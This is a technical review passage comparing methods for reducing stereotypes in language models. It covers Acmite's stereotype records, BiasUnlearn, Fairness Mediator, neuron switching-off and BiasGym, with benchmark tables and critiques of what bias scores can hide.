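Stereotypes seem to come from pre-training, whereas much of the preference for hiring women seems to arise in later training. *Bias after Prompting* found that a model's gender bias before prompting correlated strongly with its bias when prompted to resolve pronouns or answer questions. During its later training, OLMo 3 became much more likely to make workers women, but its occupational stereotypes persisted. Swapping words in pre-training text might therefore weaken the link between nurses and women but still leave a model that favors women for interviews in every job. None of these hiring studies tried swapping words in the later training data.

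## Training against whole stereotypes instead of word pairs

A stereotype links a group to an attribute, such as women to poor technical skills. Swapping words changes how a text refers to the group, and removing a gender direction changes how a model represents the group. Several newer methods target the link itself. Most start from a list of stereotypes instead of a list of words, so one entry can cover many wordings, names and pronouns.

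### Storing stereotypes as records

Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compiled such a list for *Acmite*, a method for reducing gender bias. A language model turned examples from two existing datasets into 3,953 records, each with a group, a claim about it and a subject area. It also wrote a fair reference for each record, which keeps the group and the subject but drops the generalisation. For the claim that women lack technical competence, the fair reference is that women can have technical expertise and solve complex problems independently.

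The training data consists of 3,704 short tasks, each with a neutral answer. A program finds up to three relevant records for each task. The model in training then predicts the neutral answer from the task alone (p₀), from the task plus a stereotype (pₛ), and from the task plus the matching fair reference (p_f). Training minimises

L = −log p₀(neutral answer) + λ KL(pₛ ‖ p₀) + KL(pₛ ‖ p_f)

averaged over tokens and records. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. Minimising −log p₀ teaches the model the neutral answer. KL(pₛ ‖ p₀) is small when a stereotype in the prompt makes no difference, and KL(pₛ ‖ p_f) is small when the model responds to the stereotype as it does to the fair reference.

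Training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the original weights fixed. In use, a router compares each input with the records and turns the adapter on only if the input is similar enough to at least one of them (a cosine similarity of 0.60 or more).

The two KL terms treat p₀ and p_f as fixed and adjust only pₛ. Suppose a model predicts "he" for an engineer 80% of the time, and 90% of the time when the prompt states that engineering is for men. KL(pₛ ‖ p₀) pulls the 90% down to 80% but does not directly change the 80%, which is the stereotype that matters in ordinary use. The 80% can change only through the neutral answers, or because all the predictions share the same adapter. Some carry-over seems to happen, since Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) hardly improved on StereoSet when Lan and colleagues trained it without KL(pₛ ‖ p₀). However, its CrowS-Pairs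 score improved just as much without the term as with it.

The table gives the gender scores on both benchmarks, where 50 is ideal.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, before | After | StereoSet, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.06 | 55.63 | 67.45 | 64.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.50 | 56.25 | 67.54 | 67.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.44 | 59.38 | 70.68 | 68.06 |

Every score moves towards 50, but the StereoSet scores stay far above it. For Qwen3, the StereoSet improvement is at most three examples. Acmite did better than five other methods on most of the bias scores, but CDA was not one of them. The five methods train on preferred and rejected answers (BiasDPO and GenderAlign), train on synthetic examples (SynDebias), edit weights (BiasEdit) or steer attention (DSO). BiasEdit sometimes got closer to 50, but it also made the models much worse at preferring meaningful sentences to meaningless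 ones.

The router protects general ability. Phi-4-mini lost 3 to 8 points on three tests of reasoning and common sense when the adapter was always on, but almost nothing with the router. Even with the router, Llama lost 3.2 points on a mathematics test. This is puzzling because when Lan and colleagues checked the router on Phi-4-mini, it left about 99% of that test's questions to the original model.

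The router may also make the bias scores look better than they should. At a threshold of 0.55 instead of 0.60, the adapter handled 97% of the CrowS-Pairs inputs, yet Phi-4-mini scored 58.13, barely better than with no treatment. At 0.60, the router may sometimes send the stereotyped sentence of a pair through the adapter and the other sentence through the original model, in which case the score would partly reflect differences between the two models.

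### Unlearning stereotyped sentences

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models directly on StereoSet, a benchmark that groups its sentences in threes, in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, the stereotyped option is that he doesn't speak English, the anti-stereotyped option is that he went to college and is a teacher, and the unrelated option is about dogs.

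Their method, BiasUnlearn, trains the model to make stereotyped sentences less likely than they were in the original model, with a training signal that weakens as the sentences become less likely. It also trains the model on anti-stereotyped sentences in the usual way, and uses a KL term to keep its predictions on unrelated sentences the same. Because both kinds of training move the model away from stereotypes, it can end up with the opposite bias. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues mix a few anti-stereotyped sentences into the set to be unlearned. If the gender score, for example, falls below 50 on a small development set, they swap the two sets of gender sentences, which reverses the direction of training. They stop training when the score for every type of bias is within 2 points of 50.

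They compared BiasUnlearn with a baseline that they call CDA. The table shows the gender scores.

| Model and benchmark | Untreated | "CDA" | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, StereoSet | 65.29 | 67.07 | 53.90 |
| Mistral 7B, StereoSet | 69.83 | 51.98 | 51.40 |
| Llama 3 8B, StereoSet | 75.29 | 69.05 | 54.69 |
| GPT-2 Large, CrowS-Pairs | 59.16 | 59.94 | 52.96 |
| Mistral 7B, CrowS-Pairs | 62.98 | 58.78 | 51.15 |
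| Llama 3 8B, CrowS-Pairs | 60.31 | 40.08 | 49.62 |

To cover race, religion and profession as well as gender, Liu and colleagues trained this baseline on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences, apparently without the stereotyped ones. These sentences keep the group and change the attribute, so the neighbour is still Hispanic but is now a teacher, whereas a word swap changes the group and keeps the attribute. CDA also keeps the original sentences, which balances the training data towards equal odds. Training on anti-stereotypes alone can push a model past equal odds, which could explain why Llama 3 scored 40.08. The baseline's poor results are therefore not evidence against CDA. In another comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, which is closer to CDA's balance, rarely took the overall score below 50.

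BiasUnlearn's StereoSet scores come from a model trained on other sentences from the same benchmark. CrowS-Pairs is a more independent test, but Liu and colleagues used a different checkpoint (a saved stage of training) for each benchmark, so the two sets of scores do not show that a single model does well on both.

Better evidence comes from text the models wrote freely. When the chat version of Llama 3 8B continued a passage, GPT-4 judged 50% of the continuations biased on gender before the treatment and 25% after it. In conversation, the figure hardly changed, going from 22% to 21%. The adapter also worked when Liu and colleagues trained it on the raw Llama 3 and added it to the chat version. The chat version's overall StereoSet score fell from 66.04 to 50.75. This fits the other signs that stereotypes form in pre-training and survive later training.

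### A comparison with real word swaps

*Fairness Mediator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes real CDA in its comparison, using a model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with swapped words. The paper's own method changes no weights and instead looks for the link between group and attribute in the model's MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that seem to store many facts.

They first had ChatGPT list up to 100 stereotyped concepts for each attribute, such as religion or age, and write ten sentence openings for each concept, such as "The violence was carried out by a" for violence. They recorded each MLP layer's output at the last word, along with the model's probabilities for "Muslim", "Christian" and so on as the next word. For each layer, they then trained a small network, the prober, to predict those probabilities from the layer's output. The probers were most accurate in the middle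 and late layers. Unlike relation decoders, which also predict a group from a concept, the prober is nonlinear.

When the model answers a question, the method picks the layers with the best probers (9 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B) and changes their outputs in up to 20 small steps. Each step brings the prober's predictions closer to equal probabilities for all groups. The steps stop early if the predictions are nearly equal, and a limit keeps each layer's output near its original value.

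The main test was BBQ, a set of questions that each have three possible answers: two people from different groups, and "unknown". In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't contain the answer. The bias score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means that wrong guesses favour neither the stereotype nor its opposite. The table shows results on the ambiguous questions for Llama 2 7B.

| Attribute | Untreated | CDA | Fairness Mediator |
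|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 11.86 | 2.15 | 0.07 |
| Religion | 9.68 | 2.57 | −1.29 |
| Socioeconomic status | 7.57 | −0.52 | −0.48 |
| Gender | 0.78 | 0.25 | −0.19 |

CDA does well on this test. Averaged over nine attributes, it reduced the ambiguous bias score by 42%, against 80% for Fairness Mediator. Race distorts this average, because CDA raised the score for race from 0.07 to 0.13, a trivial change that counts as an 86% increase. Without race, the averages are about 58% and 78%. The gap was wider on three other Llama models, where CDA reduced the score by 54% and Fairness Mediator by 89%, though Xiao and colleagues report only the attributes with the most bias for those models. We can learn little about gender from this test, since Llama 2 showed almost no gender bias to begin with.

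Accuracy is a bigger problem. After the treatment, Llama 2 7B answered 37.5% of the age questions and 32.6% of the religion questions correctly, where guessing would give 33%. A model that guesses at random would also have a bias score of about zero. Random changes to the same layers did not remove the bias, so the method does more than add noise. But evening out the groups makes it harder to pick the right person when the passage contains the answer. Xiao and colleagues found that the model sometimes answered "girl" when the text made clear that the boy was good at maths. Fairness Mediator lowered BBQ accuracy by 3.6% on average, and CDA lowered it by 4.3%.

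Fairness Mediator did not lower the model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, while CDA lowered it by 1.8 points. Xiao and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on unswapped Wikipedia text, so the loss may come from fine-tuning in general. CDA also backfired on a benchmark of open-ended questions. When asked whether deaf people or blind people are healthy, the original model stayed neutral, but the model trained on swapped text replied that blind people are healthy and hearing people are not, which looks like an overlearned word swap.

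Fairness Mediator also trains faster than CDA but answers more slowly. For a 13-billion-parameter model, its probers took about two minutes to train, while CDA took 15 hours. But Fairness Mediator has to make its adjustments for every question, which tripled the time per answer from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds.

### Switching off neurons

If a model stores a stereotype in a few neurons, switching off those neurons might remove the stereotype without any training. Two studies from 2026 tried this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

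In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) turned sentences from CrowS-Pairs into 1,018 triples such as (young people, lack, work ethic). For each triple, they had a language model write ten sentences with the group left blank, then measured how much each neuron in BERT contributed to filling the blank with the stereotyped group. On average, only one to three neurons per triple stood out. Switching off the neurons for a category of bias, typically 13 to 18, multiplied BERT's perplexity on the stereotyped sentences by 1.7 to 2.3. They conclude that stereotypes are located in small groups of neurons and that suppressing these neurons reduces bias.

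The evidence is weaker than that, because the perplexity of control sentences, which expressed other kinds of stereotype, also rose. In one version of BERT it doubled, which was almost as large a rise as for the targeted stereotypes. Higher perplexity also means only that BERT became less certain about the missing group. It may have become less certain about every group, and the study did not test whether BERT still preferred stereotypes to anti-stereotypes.

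D'Souza (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* D'Souza trained a classifier to tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped StereoSet sentences using the output of the models' attention heads. It was 73% accurate for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. D'Souza then estimated how much each neuron contributed to this accuracy. Removing the most influential neurons, about 5% of the total, reduced the classifier to guessing. But when D'Souza switched off 400 of these neurons in the models themselves, the StereoSet score fell only from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama.

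D'Souza attributes this to redundancy. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so switching off a neuron doesn't remove information that is already in the total. A classifier given only GPT-2's word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, was also right 73% of the time.

That last figure suggests another explanation, that the influential neurons may have had little to do with stereotypes. In one StereoSet example, the stereotyped word is "dirty" and the anti-stereotyped word is "clean". A classifier could often pick the stereotyped sentence by noticing the more negative word, without any information about how the model links that word to a group. Voria and colleagues similarly found that their suppression made a BERT without fine-tuning worse at judging sentiment and tone. Under either explanation, a classifier's failure to find a stereotype does not mean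 that the model has lost it, as the work on word embeddings and concept erasure also found.

### What a score of 50 can hide

Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 65 of 100 pairs from StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs. Reversing 15 of those preferences gives a perfect score of 50, even if the other 50 stereotypes are as strong as before. The score also ignores the size of each preference, so small changes to 15 pairs with almost equally likely sentences would be enough. BiasUnlearn stops training when the score reaches 50, so its near-perfect averages do not show that the individual stereotypes are gone.

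Some treatments push the score below 50, so the model favours anti-stereotypes. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), a method called HEIMAT lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 60.48 to 51.86, but lowered the smaller TinyBERT's from 58.16 to 46.22. The paper treats the shift towards anti-stereotypes as beneficial because the score ends up closer to 50, though users still get a model with a weaker bias in the opposite direction. Without the KL term, BiasUnlearn took GPT-2 Large to 43.14 after 1,000 steps, compared with 53.73 for the full method. Acmite's fair references reduce this risk because they describe individual differences instead of claiming the reverse of the stereotype.

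Results also depend on how closely the test resembles the training data. BiasUnlearn trained on StereoSet and cut Llama 3 8B's gender score on it by about 21 points. Acmite trained on other datasets and cut the same score by less than 3 points for the similar Llama 3.1 8B. The methods differ in many other ways, but results on text that wasn't designed to test for bias would probably be closer to Acmite's.

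### Stereotypes missing from the list

A list of stereotypes can match sentences that contain no word on a swap list. For example, a record about women and technical competence can match a sentence about Mary, or about a volleyball player who applies for an engineering job. But if no record covers a stereotype, Acmite may send sentences that express it to the original model, which still has the stereotype. Lan and colleagues report no test on stereotypes missing from the records. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data also omit many countries, ethnic groups and religions. Fairness Mediator depends on the stereotypes that ChatGPT can name, which are likely to be the well-known ones.

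Xiao and colleagues tried a list of only 20 concepts about religion instead of 100, and the ambiguous bias score still fell from 9.68 to −1.14, about as far as with the full list. This suggests the training affects some stereotypes that aren't on the list, because evening out the probabilities of religious groups may work for any concept. But they did not check which test questions the 20 concepts covered, and accuracy on religion was close to guessing. They also tested 20 sentences with a new word order, such as "___ carried out the violence", and the gap in probability for "Muslim" fell from 0.152 to 0.061. However, these sentences only reworded stereotypes like the ones on the list.

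In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a stereotype about a country that does not exist. They added a new token for the country and trained only that token's vector, using 500 paragraphs that describe the country's people as, for example, always late. They compared the model's answers about the invented country and about real ones to find the attention heads that push it towards the stereotyped answer. They then switched those heads off and tested the model on stereotypes about real countries, such as that Italians are reckless drivers. They report that switching off the heads also reduced biases that were not part of the fine-tuning. If so, some of the heads handle stereotypes about nationality in general, much as one relation decoder can work for jobs, degrees and traits.

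Evidence is mixed on whether treating one kind of bias also reduces others. HEIMAT trained only on gender and race, but scores for religion, nationality, physical appearance and socioeconomic status also improved. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four methods on ten models: a prompt against bias, BiasEdit and two versions of projection. Each test targeted one of gender, race, religion and profession. Reducing the targeted bias frequently made another kind worse or made the model less coherent.

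Neither study tests listed and unlisted stereotypes separately within one kind of bias. Webster and colleagues made the equivalent split for names, swapping those from A to M and testing those from N to Z. The same design would work for stereotypes. For example, researchers could train one model on half of Acmite's records and another on ordinary swapped text, then measure the stereotypes from the other half of the records in both models.
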